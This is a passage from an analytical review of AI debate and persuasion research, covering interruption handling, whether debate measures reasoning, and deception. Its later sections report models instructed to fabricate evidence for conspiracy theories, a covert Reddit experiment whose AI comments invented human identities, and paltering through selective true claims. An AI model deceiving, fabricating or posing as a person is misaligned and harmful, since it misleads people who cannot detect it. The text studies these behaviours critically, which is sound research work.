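People did far better on the same recordings, choosing the right action in 81.2% of the interruption cases. Their task was easier, since they only had to say, about every two seconds, whether the model should interrupt, and didn't have to compose the interruption or start speaking. The result still shows that the right moments were usually recognisable.

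Even the few successes may not reflect much skill. Moshi had the highest interruption score, but when told to listen silently, it did so only 12.8% of the time. Telling it to interrupt raised its interruption score by 2.5 points, which could be chance. It probably talked over users so often that it sometimes did so at the right moment. The same instruction did not change Gemini Live's score.

The exact percentages depend on a judge model, which was unreliable at recognising these rare successes. People also checked 30 of the interruption cases and found four real successes, of which the judge recognised only two. Correcting for this might raise the scores somewhat, but it would not bring them near the human figure.

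Tang and colleagues found that models often gave a suitable response too late, after the user had finished. The models may therefore have recognised some of the errors but been unable to act on them in time. A voice system that relies on a separate detector to determine when the user has finished can't interrupt, however well it understands the argument.

Debate in text removes that obstacle. In *Interruptible Multi-Agent Debate*, Kimura, Fukuda and colleagues (2026) had three copies of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, discuss 1,000 multiple-choice questions. The speaker's message appeared one sentence at a time. After each sentence, the other two copies chose whether to listen or interrupt and rated the urgency of speaking from 0 to 9. The copy with the most urgent interruption spoke next, and the rest of the original message was discarded.

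When two of the three models started with a wrong answer, the group reached the right one 49.5% of the time if the models could interrupt, 43.7% if they could bid for the next turn but not interrupt, and 37.2% if they spoke in a fixed order. When only one started with a wrong answer, the figures were 79.2%, 73.8% and 68.7%.

Interruptions corrected listeners more often than they misled them. When two models were initially wrong, 15.2% of interruptions led a listener from a wrong answer to the right one, and 7.1% did the reverse. But uninterrupted messages in the same system had similar rates, 14.3% and 6.5%. The gain may therefore have come partly from the sentence-by-sentence format, which let the models reconsider more often.

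This was a small study of one weak model on one kind of question. The models were cooperating to find the correct answer and were under no time pressure. The study suggests that a model can use interruptions to correct errors when the format allows it, but not that a voice model could do the same against an opponent in real time.

### Friendly and hostile interruptions

The failures in EchoChain have close counterparts in debate. In an invented continuation of the bus debate, Anna has given up her claim about traffic and now argues that free buses would help people on low incomes get to work. Ben cuts in to say that the city already gives them free passes. Anna shows contextual inertia when she replies that this is an important point, then carries on describing how fares keep the poorest residents at home.

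Ben interrupts again to ask how the city would pay, and Anna answers that cleaner air would save money on healthcare. Her answer relies on the fall in traffic that she could not defend earlier, so it resembles interruption amnesia. If she then spends the rest of her time on the budget and never returns to jobs, this is objective displacement. Ben then no longer has to answer her strongest argument.

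The right response to an interruption can be different in a debate, however. A user who rules out caffeine knows what they want, so a model should accept the new information. But Ben may be wrong about the free passes, or right about them but wrong that they settle the matter, and Anna then has to reject or limit his point and continue. EchoChain's three types do not include giving way to a bad objection, so a model that had learned to accept every correction could score well on the test but needlessly lose a debate.

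Ben also benefits if Anna loses track of her argument, whereas the user in EchoChain wants the task finished. Ben can wait until she is about to give her evidence and attack her exact words. EchoChain's interruptions come after a fixed delay, and the language model writes them without access to the reply they will cut off. Reviewers also removed conversations with adversarial phrasing that would be unlikely in ordinary use. These choices make sense for testing an assistant, but they leave out much of what makes an opponent difficult.

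Hostile interruptions may be easier to handle than a user's in some respects. A debater can prepare for likely objections and, under many rules, refuse to take a question. An opponent's aim is predictable, while a user might change the request in any direction. A model that did badly on EchoChain could therefore do better in a formal debate than its score suggests, especially if the rules allowed few interruptions.

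Researchers could measure the difference directly by writing pairs of interruptions with the same content, one from a helpful partner and one from an opponent. If half of the claims were false, a model that accepted everything would be right only half of the time. Researchers could also deliver the same claims after the model had finished speaking, as Modi and colleagues did, to test whether it gave way because of the objection or the interruption.

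## Reasoning: what a debate win shows about it

When Ben objects that the city already gives free passes to people on low incomes, Anna has to work out whether his point defeats her argument or only narrows it. This looks like reasoning, and some researchers therefore expect debates to measure reasoning better than exams do. Their case amounts to a short argument:

1. Rebutting an opponent requires inference.
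2. Memorised answers do not survive an opponent.
3. Debate wins therefore measure reasoning better than static tasks do.

The first premise is too strong. Project Debater could rebut people with stored replies, without inferring how their arguments fitted together. A language model can do something similar from memory. Ben's objection that new bus passengers would otherwise have walked is good, but a model could recall it if its training data included a few articles on free public transport.

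A model has a harder time avoiding inference when its reply depends on something particular to the debate, such as a concession two turns earlier. Researchers could check for this dependence by moving a rebuttal into another debate on the same motion. If it fits equally well there, the model could have written it without reading its opponent's speech.

The conclusion also follows only if judges reward good rebuttals. In *Evaluating the Performance of Large Language Models via Debates*, Moniri, Hassani and Dobriban (2024) had nine models debate 25 open questions, such as whether alternative energy can replace fossil fuels. GPT-4 judged the debates and chose the main reason for each verdict from a list of six. It chose clarity and coherence most often, ahead of counterarguments and factuality. A judge model's stated reason may not be its real one, but these results are little evidence that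 the better reasoner won.

The resulting ranking put only about three of the 36 pairs of models in a different order from Chatbot Arena's ranking, which is based on users' preferences. Those debates may therefore have measured much the same thing as Chatbot Arena.

### Exam questions turned into debates

An exam question illustrates the second premise. A bus drives 60 km at 30 km/h and returns at 60 km/h. Its average speed is 40 km/h, because the 120 km take three hours. A model trained on this question could answer "40" without being able to derive it. If an opponent argued for 45, the midpoint of the two speeds, the model might be unable to defend its answer.

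*Pretraining on the Test Set Is No Longer All You Need* (Cao and Zhao, 2025) presents a benchmark built on this idea. It uses 50 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, with the wrong options removed. One model receives the official answer and defends it. The other is told that this answer is incorrect and must propose and defend an alternative. The judge, GPT-4o, sees the question and the debate but not which answer is official. After two rounds, it can name a winner or ask for another round, up to five. If there is still no winner, the official answer wins.

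Eleven models each debated every other model on every question, from both sides, for a total of 5,500 debates, or 1,000 per model. The debates took little more than 11,000 rounds in total, about two per debate, so the judge nearly always decided as soon as it could, and a typical debater spoke only twice.

Debate wins ranked the models much as exam accuracy did, with a rank correlation of 0.89. DeepSeek V3 won the most debates (759) and came second on the exam, while Mistral 7B came last on both. Cao and Zhao attribute the remaining differences to reasoning skills that the exam misses, and give the example of Claude 3.5 Haiku, which ranked two places higher in debate. But the exam had 50 questions, and one of the two models Haiku overtook had beaten it there by a single correct answer.

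The close match between debate and exam rankings means that the two probably measure something similar, but it does not show that debates measure it better.

Another advantage of debates, according to Cao and Zhao, is that a debater's opponents can keep improving, whereas an exam has a maximum score. This is a good reason to use debates once exams no longer separate the best models. But it would apply equally to chess, so it is little evidence of what debates measure.

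### A model that had seen the answers

The strongest evidence for the second premise comes from a model that Cao and Zhao contaminated on purpose. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on the 50 test questions, which raised its exam accuracy from 50% to 82%. The retrained model then won 46% of the time in debates against the original version.

With 100 debates, the margin of error is about ten points either way, so the training may have made no difference to the model's debating. The smaller changes are even weaker evidence. Against DeepSeek V3, the contaminated model's win rate when attacking the official answer fell from 12% to 6%. The paper calls this a substantial drop, but it is a difference of three debates out of 50.

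The result rules out a large gain. A model that scored 82% through real ability would have been about level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on this exam, and strong models in the tournament typically won 70% to 90% of their debates against weaker ones. A developer who trained a model on the answers could inflate its exam score but apparently not its debate results.

However, the design almost guarantees this result. Both debaters receive the official answer, so remembering it gives neither an advantage, and the contaminated model's memory may even hinder it when it has to argue for a different answer. Removing the advantage of memorisation is useful for a benchmark, but the experiment does not show that an opponent can expose a memorised answer.

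To test that, each model would have to choose its own answer before defending it. Contamination might then help, because the model would start from the right answer more often. Researchers would also need to train a second copy of the model on unrelated exam questions, because training a small model on any short answers could make it argue worse.

Models can memorise arguments as well as answers. If the training data had included a worked solution to each question, the contaminated model could have recited the steps in the debate. Arguments about common policy motions are widely available online, so using new motions would protect against memorisation better than changing the format.

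### Models that question one another

An opponent that chooses what to ask next could expose memorised answers more effectively. In *LivingArena* (Chen, Tu and colleagues, 2026), models write exam questions for one another. The questioner looks for a weakness in its opponent's earlier answers, then submits a new question with a reference answer and a way to check it. Three judge models that are not competing must all accept the question before the opponent sees it, and they then decide by majority whether the reply is correct.

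A questioner gains a point when its opponent fails to answer correctly and loses one when the judges reject the question. The opponent gains a point for each correct answer. The questioner gets fewer points for repeatedly asking about the same subject, except in the last two of the ten rounds. Ten models played 3,600 rounds.

The questioners followed up on weaknesses. After an opponent failed, the next question stayed in the same subject 20.2% of the time, compared with 4.0% after a correct answer. Failures also tended to recur. Once one model had exposed an opponent's failure in a subject, new questions from other models made that opponent fail there 18.3% of the time, compared with 3.6% in subjects where it had not failed before.

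Chen and colleagues take this as evidence of weaknesses specific to each model. But some of the difference must come from overall model ability and subject difficulty, because two of the ten models failed about a third of all questions, and most models had more trouble with mathematics and logic than with history. Failures would recur in weak models and hard subjects even if no model had a specific weakness. A comparison that controlled for both factors would show how much the follow-up questions revealed about specific weaknesses.

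Writing questions was also a separate skill from answering them. Claude Opus 4.6 answered 91.3% of questions correctly, but the judges rejected 30.0% of the questions it wrote, the highest share of any model. In some rejected questions, a model found a flaw while checking its own answer and corrected its working but not the question. An exam that only collects answers would not detect this failure, which resembles a debater's failure to keep a case consistent.

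### Debates and correct answers can give different rankings

Chen and colleagues found that LivingArena's overall ranking had a rank correlation of 0.314 with MMLU-Pro accuracy, 0.406 with Chatbot Arena and −0.018 with Auto-Arena. In Auto-Arena, two models answer the same question, criticise each other and revise their answers, and then a committee of judge models picks a winner.

The first comparison used only six models and the others ten, so none of these figures is detectably different from zero. The true correlation with the debates could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.6. The individual results are still informative.

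| Model | Reasoning setting | Questions answered correctly in LivingArena | Rank as questioner in LivingArena | Rank in Auto-Arena debates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | medium | 98.6% | 1 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | high | 97.6% | 5 | 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | high | 97.4% | 2 | 9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | high | 96.3% | 4 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | medium | 96.0% | 3 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | high | 91.3% | 10 | 3 |
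| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | high | 88.1% | 8 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | high | 84.7% | 6 | 1 |
| GPT-5.2 | none | 66.6% | 7 | 7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | minimal | 64.7% | 9 | 10 |

Chen and colleagues explain the mismatch with debate by noting that LivingArena also measures how well a model writes questions. This can't be the whole explanation, because the debate ranking barely follows the share of correct answers either (rank correlation of about 0.18). Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 97.4% of its questions correctly but came ninth in the debates, two places below GPT-5.2, which failed a third of its questions with its reasoning switched off.

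Debate results in *Pretraining on the Test Set* matched exam scores far better, probably because the models' accuracies varied so widely, from 34% to 80%. Almost any sensible test would put such models in roughly the right order. The rank correlation was 0.89 across all the models but only 0.66 among the six most accurate. A debate benchmark can therefore seem to measure reasoning well when it compares strong models with weak ones, yet be much less reliable for choosing between the best models.

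Judges may do better when they have a reference answer to check against. On the Auto-Arena questions that came with one, the debate ranking correlated at 0.552 with LivingArena's ranking, compared with −0.236 on the questions without one. With ten models, this difference could be chance, but it is what one would expect if judges go by presentation when they can't tell who is right.

### Debating with and without reasoning

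Mazur rates some models separately with and without reasoning, which allows a more direct test. If debate wins measured reasoning well, the version with reasoning should win clearly.

Reasoning raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's rating by 19 points and GPT-5.4's by 56. If the ratings use the chess scale, Claude Sonnet 4.6 would beat its non-reasoning version about 53% of the time, and GPT-5.4 would beat its own about 58% of the time.

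Even these small gains are uncertain. The average model on the June leaderboard had about 90 matchups, so its rating has a 95% margin of error of about 51 points by the simplest estimate. The margin for the difference between two such ratings is about 72 points, so neither gain can be distinguished from zero. The average of the two gains is 38 points, with a margin of 51. At the top of that range, the reasoning version would win only slightly more than 60% of the time.

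Reasoning makes a much larger difference on questions with checkable answers than in debates. On spoken reasoning questions, for example, GPT-Realtime-2 made about an eighth as many mistakes at its high reasoning setting as at its minimal one. Error rates and win rates aren't directly comparable, but if such mistakes decided debates, a model that improved this much would presumably win most of them.

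One possible explanation is that debating public policy motions doesn't require long chains of inference. To defend free buses, a model mostly needs to know the relevant facts, recognize which objections matter and argue clearly. Reasoning before each turn may add little to what the model already knows.

The version without reasoning may also do some of its thinking in the speech itself, because it writes out its argument step by step and each sentence can build on the one before. If so, the comparison is between private reasoning and reasoning within the speech, and a small gap would not show that debate needs little reasoning.

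The judges could be responsible too. Suppose the reasoning version identifies a contradiction between Ben's two main points, while the other version writes a smooth reply to each. A judge that misses the contradiction may rate the two speeches about equally, or may prefer the smoother one.

Having the two versions of one model debate questions with known answers would help to separate these explanations. If reasoning produced a large gain in debates about mathematics but not in debates about policy, the motions or the judges would probably be the cause. If it produced little gain in either, the model may already be reasoning as it writes. The test would need at least 150 debates to distinguish a 58% win rate from an even one, and nearly 1,100 for 53%.

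### Whether the true side wins

Debate would be better evidence of reasoning if the true side had an advantage, because a debater who worked out the truth would then win more often. Early evidence was encouraging. *Arguing for the Truth* summarises a 2024 experiment by Khan and colleagues in which two models argued for opposing answers to a question, and a weaker judge with less information chose between them. Making the debaters more persuasive helped the judge find the correct answer.

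The judge's lack of information probably explains much of this. When the answer is in a text that only the debaters can read, the true side can usually cite more supporting passages, and the judge learns what the text contains. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, note that debate's advantage in such experiments weakened when the judge could also see the text. *Inference-Only Debate Experiments Using Math Problems* found that the link between persuasive debaters and accurate judges disappeared when the judge lacked reasoning ability rather than information.

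The debates on converted exam questions suggest that truth has only a small advantage in them. Cao and Zhao publish results for each side in three pairings, or 300 debates if each pairing covered all 50 questions from both sides. The official answer won about 56% of them. It won 52 out of 100 when the debaters were two versions of Llama and therefore about equally skilled.

The debaters' skill mattered far more than which side had the official answer. When it argued against the official answer, DeepSeek V3 beat Llama 78% of the time and Mistral 7B 90% of the time. Cao and Zhao present the result against Mistral as proof that their benchmark measures competence. It also shows that a capable model can usually win while arguing against the official answer if a weak model defends it.

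Some of those alternative answers may have been defensible, because a question written for multiple choice can become ambiguous when the options are removed. The judge's instructions also included the line "you do not need to determine the correct answer yourself". GPT-4o scored 72% on the same questions when it took the exam, so it might have identified the official answer more often by ignoring the debates.

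### When a critic helps the judge

Elasky and colleagues asked whether debate helps a weak judge recognise a strong model's mistakes. A proposer solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle and argued for its solution, and a weaker judge had to say whether the solution was correct. In the debate condition, the judge also heard a critic running on the same model as the proposer, which first decided whether it agreed and then argued for its view. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, the judge heard only the proposer.

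The programming set had 976 problems and the logic set had 120. Tests or hidden solutions determined which answers were right. The researchers scored the judge on how well it identified correct and incorrect solutions, with equal weight for each, so a judge that approved everything would score poorly. They also reviewed transcripts of the judge's correct verdicts to see how often it had checked the solution for itself.

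| Debaters | Judge | Task | Change in judge's score from consultancy to debate (points) | Judge checked for itself: consultancy | Judge checked for itself: debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
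| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

Debate helped in the first three pairings, although the gain for Qwen3.5-122B fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. The other two changes could be due to chance. Where debate helped, the judge accepted fewer wrong solutions and rejected about as many correct ones as before.

In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge treated its objections as claims to check. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge mostly summarised what it had heard. This pattern is plausible, but it rests on only five pairings and needs more cases. *When does debate help a weak judge?* extends the experiments to mathematics and adds that the unsuccessful judges made basic arithmetic mistakes when they did check.

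Almost all the gain came from the critic's first speech. Removing the later speeches changed between 1% and 6% of the verdicts in the successful pairings and made no measurable difference to accuracy. If a critic shows that a program fails when the input is zero, a judge who can work through that case needs little further argument. The result counts against the idea that long exchanges bring out reasoning that a single critique would miss. It doesn't show that rebuttal is useless, because the critic's first speech already answers the proposer's solution.

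The experiment also favored the truth more than a contest would, because both debaters argued for what they had concluded and the critic was free to agree. In a debate benchmark, one side has to defend its position whether or not it is true, and a good debater will look for the argument that best hides the position's weaknesses.

### Why a known answer matters

When debaters swap sides on a question that has a correct answer, each one argues for that answer in half of its debates. If the correct side always won, every debater would win exactly half of its debates, and the benchmark could not rank them.

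A ranking by total wins includes debates won with the wrong answer. DeepSeek V3 defended the official answer in 500 debates but won 759, so at least 259 of its wins were for answers that the exam counts as wrong. Finding and defending a plausible alternative can take reasoning, but it is a different ability from finding the truth, and the total combines the two.

With a known answer, researchers can separate them. In this invented example, two debaters face the same opponents and the same judge:

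| | Wins with the correct answer | Wins with a wrong answer | Wins overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| First debater | 90% | 30% | 60% |
| Second debater | 65% | 55% | 60% |

The first debater usually wins with the correct answer and seldom with a wrong one. The second wins almost as often with a wrong answer as with the correct one, which suggests that it wins more by persuasion than by being right. A motion about free buses has no agreed correct answer, so only the last column could be filled in, and the two debaters would look identical.

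A known answer also lets researchers check the judge. If the judge picks the correct side only 56% of the time, its verdicts are weak evidence of who was right, even if it ranks the debaters consistently.

Games offer another fixed standard. In *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win*, Patel (2026) had models play Blood on the Clocktower, in which the good team tries to identify and execute a hidden "Demon" before the evil team kills them all. The rules determine the winner, so no judge has to assess the arguments, but a team can win by bluffing as well as by inference.

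The correct side can win with a bad argument. Anna could defend 40 km/h by claiming that buses always average two-thirds of their top speed, which is false but gives the right figure here. *The Confident Liar* (Keramati, Cheok and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures the quality of an argument separately from the correctness of the final answer.

A model's confidence, measured by the probability it gives to each word as it writes, can help reveal bad arguments. In essay-scoring debates, lower confidence distinguished a seriously flawed argument from a sound one about 80% of the time for the model that spoke first, but only 63% of the time for its critic (50% would be chance). Confidence is therefore a poor guide to the quality of the replies, which are the part of a debate that an exam lacks.

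Questions with known answers leave out much of what people debate. For example, whether free buses are worth the cost depends on how much a city values shorter journeys for poor passengers compared with more frequent evening services, which an answer key can't settle. A model could defend solutions to mathematics problems very well and still weigh such trade-offs badly.

Some questions in a policy debate still have definite answers that researchers could check, such as whether the city already gives free passes to people on low incomes, and whether Anna's conclusion would follow if it did. If a benchmark scored a few of these points in each debate alongside the overall verdict, it could show whether the winner also made fewer errors.

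## Deception: what debate and persuasion tests show about it

Counting a debater's false statements would not show which ones the debater knew were false. If Anna wrongly says that free buses cut car traffic by a fifth in some city, she may have misremembered a report or made the figure up. The listener hears the same sentence either way, but Anna is being deceptive only if she made the figure up.

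### What counts as deception

A speaker deceives a listener by deliberately causing them to believe something the speaker thinks is false, whether or not it actually is. If Anna thinks traffic rose but convinces her listener that it fell, she has deceived them on this definition, even if traffic did fall. If she sincerely repeats a false figure, she has only made an error.

People disagree about whether language models have beliefs as humans do, but the definition can work with consistent answers instead. If a model always answers that traffic rose when asked neutrally, however the question is worded, researchers can treat that answer as what the model takes to be true.

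Arguing an assigned side is not deception if the audience knows about the assignment. Suppose Anna is assigned to argue for free buses, which she privately opposes. Listeners who know that the organisers chose her side won't mistake her speech for her own opinion. But they do expect the facts she cites to be true, so she can still deceive them by citing facts she knows are false.

Leaving out contrary evidence is harder to classify. Suppose traffic fell in one city with free buses and stayed the same in five others, and Anna mentions only the first. Judges expect Anna to select evidence that helps her side and Ben to supply the rest. A listener who never hears from Ben may conclude that free buses usually reduce traffic. If Anna wants the listener to believe this and knows it is wrong, she has deceived them without saying anything false.

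An AI that hides what it is can deceive people about who they are talking to, even if everything it says about the debate topic is true. In the experiments with expert persuaders, the researchers did not tell the people being persuaded whether they were chatting with a person or an AI. The researchers made that decision, so it is not evidence about the models. But if a model claimed to be a bus driver in a debate about buses, the model itself would be actively deceiving people.

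### Defending a false answer

The exam question about a bus's average speed shows how the definition applies when a model has to defend a wrong answer. The model argues for 45 km/h, but the right answer is 40 km/h.

If the model has confused the average speed with the midpoint of the two speeds, it is making an error. Cao and Zhao's debates on exam questions encouraged such errors because one debater was told that the official answer was incorrect. A debater that believed this had been deceived and was not itself being deceptive.

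If the model knows that the answer is 40 but argues for 45, it isn't deceiving a judge who knows that it had to take that side. But it might also claim that the bus spent equal time on each leg, which would make 45 correct. In fact, the outward leg takes two hours and the return takes one. If the model knows this and the judge believes the claim, the model has deceived the judge.

Formal debating generally lets people defend views they reject but not make up facts, and a judge who can't look anything up has to take some claims on trust. Expecting the judge to discount everything an advocate says, as a poker player discounts a bluff, would be fair if both sides were allowed to invent evidence.

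Whether a statement is deceptive also depends on the audience. Even "the answer is 45" would be deceptive if the model gave the same speech to a pupil who had asked for help and didn't know about the model's assignment.

### False claims can persuade as well as true ones

People being persuaded are in much the same position as the pupil, and they seem to be bad at noticing false claims. Hackenburg and colleagues found that, across their 13 groups of persuaders, the number of accurate claims explained 75% of the variation in persuasive effect, while the total number of claims explained 89%. If people had ignored the false claims, the number of accurate ones should have been the better predictor.

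With only 13 groups, the 75% figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 92%, so the gap between the two is weak evidence by itself. Stronger evidence is that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. Persuadees also rated whether their partner had "lied or made things up". These ratings had a correlation of just 0.05 with the share of claims that were inaccurate, so differences in accuracy explained about 0.25% of the variance in suspicion.

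In *The Levers of Political Persuasion*, Hackenburg and colleagues found that changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. The table shows three of the changes they compared. The last two apply to open models.

| Change | Persuasive effect (points) | Share of claims rated accurate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Using the March 2025 release of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 one | +3.5 | −12.5 |
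| Selecting the replies that a second model predicts will persuade most | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Training on the most persuasive earlier conversations | +0.3 (could be chance) | +4.9 |

Instructions to use facts and evidence also lowered the share of accurate claims by the newer GPT-4o, from 78% to 62%, but raised its number of claims per conversation from under 10 to over 25. It therefore made roughly ten false claims per conversation instead of two, and about 16 accurate ones instead of fewer than eight. The number of claims may have been what persuaded people, and the falsehoods a by-product of making so many.

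One comparison supports this explanation. Llama 3.1 405B was no more persuasive when the researchers told it to use fabricated information. But the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so the comparison provides little evidence about how persuasive large-scale fabrication could be.

These results show that false claims can persuade listeners, who seldom notice them and seem to find them about as convincing as true ones. They do not show that any model intended to deceive, because the fact-checkers compared each claim with evidence on the web, not with what the model would have said if asked neutrally. A model that has to produce 25 facts may run out of ones it knows well and fill the gap with plausible guesses.

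### Persuading people to believe conspiracies

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rate how likely it was to be true, from 0 to 100. Each person then chatted with a model instructed to argue either for the theory or against it. In three of the four experiments, the instructions also allowed the model to invent evidence. An automated fact-check classified 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true.

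The table gives the average change in belief toward the position the model argued for and the share of the model's supporting claims that were false.

| Model | Could invent evidence | Change when arguing for the theory | Change when arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | Yes | 13.6 | 12.1 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o | Yes | 11.9 | 12.9 | 22.8% |
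| GPT-4o | No, accurate claims only | 4.6 | 11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Yes | 23.2 | 17.1 | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | Yes | 20.9 | 18.5 | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Yes | 16.1 | 25.3 | 88.6% |

When GPT-4o could invent evidence, it was about as good at promoting conspiracies as at debunking them. In the first experiment, though, debunking moved 16% of people by at least 40 points, while arguing for the theory moved 7% that far.

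The experiments had no control group that chatted about an unrelated topic. Costello and colleagues justify this with earlier studies in which such groups hardly changed their beliefs. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* reports that *Science* has issued an expression of concern about one of those studies because of inconsistencies in its data, though the study's authors say a reanalysis supports the findings. The missing group matters less here because a general drift in belief could not have moved people in both directions.

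The third experiment gives the best evidence that a model made claims it took to be false. Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments cut its share of false claims from 22.8% to 5.9%. It could evidently distinguish many false claims from true ones, so its false claims in the earlier experiment were probably not all mistakes. Some of the drop may have another cause, such as the model choosing vaguer claims that are harder to get wrong.

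The same instruction reduced the model's success at promoting conspiracies by about two-thirds, partly because the model failed to argue for the theory in 15% of conversations and often ended up arguing against it. When it did argue for the theory, it kept 64% of its earlier effect while saying very little that was false. Costello and colleagues call this paltering, which means misleading people with true statements, as Anna would by mentioning only the city where traffic fell. A fact-checker who checked each claim separately would find almost nothing wrong.

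The share of false claims is therefore a poor measure of how much a model misleads. Of the three newer models in the table, Claude Opus 4.6 made the fewest false claims when promoting conspiracies and changed beliefs the most. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but they show that the two measures can rank models differently.

A fourth newer model, GPT-5.2, had the same instructions but tried to promote the theory in only 21% of conversations. More often it argued against the theory, and people who talked to it ended up believing the theory 14 points less. Models can evidently decline to deceive even when instructed to. The experiment shows that the models that complied were willing to follow such instructions, but it doesn't show whether they tend to deceive without them.

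Participants did not recognize the deception. In the first two experiments, they rated the AI's arguments as stronger, more informative and no more biased when it promoted the theory than when it debunked it. But an analysis of all four experiments found slightly better ratings for debunking, so it isn't clear that people prefer an AI that misleads them.

Correcting the false claims afterwards worked well. One participant went from 49% to 99% confident that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour after GPT-4o supplied fabricated evidence. A second conversation, in which another copy of GPT-4o corrected the false claims, lowered this to 10%. In the first experiment, such corrections lowered belief by an average of 19 points, to below its starting level. But participants had just read a notice that the AI might have used false information, and no one was still defending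 the theory. Ben would have neither advantage when rebutting Anna in a debate.

### The Zurich experiment

Everyone in the conspiracy experiments knew they were talking to an AI, agreed to take part after being warned that information might be inaccurate, and received a correction if the model had promoted the theory. Between November 2024 and March 2025, University of Zurich researchers secretly posted AI-written arguments on the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, whose users had none of these protections.

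*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), an anonymous abstract, describes the method. For each post, models drafted 16 replies, and a judge model picked one in a knockout tournament. In one version, the drafting models also received the user's likely age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had inferred from the user's past posts. A researcher reviewed each reply before an account published it.

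Forum users award a "delta" to a comment that changes their view. The AI comments earned one 17% of the time without personal details, 18% with them, and 9% when written by a model trained on successful past comments. Human comments earned one 2.7% of the time. These figures cover only 478 of the 1,061 posts, because the researchers discarded posts that users later deleted. Pursuit's *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person* objects that the study did not control for bots, and that some of the users who changed their minds may have been AI.

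The accounts also posed as people with invented identities. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, analysed 1,532 of the comments after Reddit allowed the forum's moderators to release them. They used a language model to label each comment and found no systematic errors when they checked 100 of its identity labels. In 43% of the comments, the writer claimed an identity, such as a profession, an ethnicity or a personal experience. An AI has no job, ethnicity or past, so all of these claims were false.

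Neither paper reports whether comments with invented identities earned more deltas than the others, so the false identities may have contributed little to the accounts' success.

Linch thinks how easily the models lied is more informative than how many minds they changed. The comments show that the models' safeguards failed to prevent these lies. They are weaker evidence that the models are inclined to deceive, because selecting among drafts could have filled the accounts with invented identities even if the models seldom wrote them. If one draft in 16 told a moving personal story and the judge model favoured such stories, that draft would often win.

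The researchers also misled a model by falsely stating, in the prompt for inferring personal details, that the users had given informed consent, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. A model that drafted "I am a black man" may have treated the task as writing for a character. The researcher who approved the comment knew that forum users would take it as true, so the researcher meets the definition of deception whether or not the model does.

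Critics objected that the researchers had experimented on people without consent, profiled them, and impersonated vulnerable groups. The information scientist Casey Fiesler called the experiment "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen", quoted in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). Sara Gilbert of Cornell University argued that it had also harmed the forum, because members could no longer trust that they were debating people.

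The researchers replied that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible, and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rule against AI comments. According to their abstract, the university's ethics committee approved the study. A university spokesperson told 404 Media that the committee had called it "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. The committee's advice was not binding. The lead researcher received a formal warning. The team later apologised, decided not to publish the results and stopped using the data, as reported in Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*.

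A covert test has the advantage that people behave naturally when they don't know they are being studied. But Costello and colleagues measured how well models can mislead consenting participants, and corrected the false beliefs afterwards. Their experiments answered much of the same question with far less risk, which weakens the case that secrecy was necessary.

### Why lying is easier to score in hidden-role games

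Deception is much easier to identify in hidden-role games. In Werewolf, a few players secretly receive the role of werewolf and learn who the other werewolves are, while the villagers know only their own roles. Each night the werewolves remove a villager, and each day all the players discuss who the werewolves might be and vote to remove someone. The villagers win if they vote out every werewolf.

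In the game Werewolf, software can score a werewolf's statement "I am a villager" as a lie without a judge, because the rules establish that it is false and the game's records show that the player had learned its real role. An open debate about free buses has no record of what the debater knows, and often no agreed truth to check the debater's claims against.

Blood on the Clocktower, the game in Patel's benchmark, shows why a scorer needs a record of what each player knows as well as the truth. The Drunk, one of its characters, is a player on the good team who is given a false role at the start and believes it. A Drunk who announces that role isn't lying, but a scorer who looked only at the true roles would count the claim as deception.

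The vote also shows whether a deception worked. Suppose two of seven players are werewolves. If everyone votes at random, each player has a one in seven chance (14%) of being eliminated in the first vote. A model that is eliminated 40% of the time as a werewolf but 10% as a villager gives itself away, while one eliminated 14% of the time in either role hides its role perfectly. It is important to compare the same model in both roles because some models may sound suspicious in either.

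Scores in social deduction games such as Werewolf measure a model's ability to deceive, not its inclination to. All the players have agreed to a game that rewards bluffing, and a werewolf that tells the truth about its role will usually lose. A model could play a werewolf very well and never mislead a user outside the game. Most of the lies in these games are about the players' roles and actions, so the games don't test whether a model can invent convincing evidence about the world.

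### What a debate test would need

Measuring deception in a debate requires known truths and a record of what the model takes to be true, both of which a game provides. Researchers could choose motions that depend on checkable facts, such as how traffic changed in particular cities. In a separate session, before assigning the model a side, they would ask it about each fact several times in different words.

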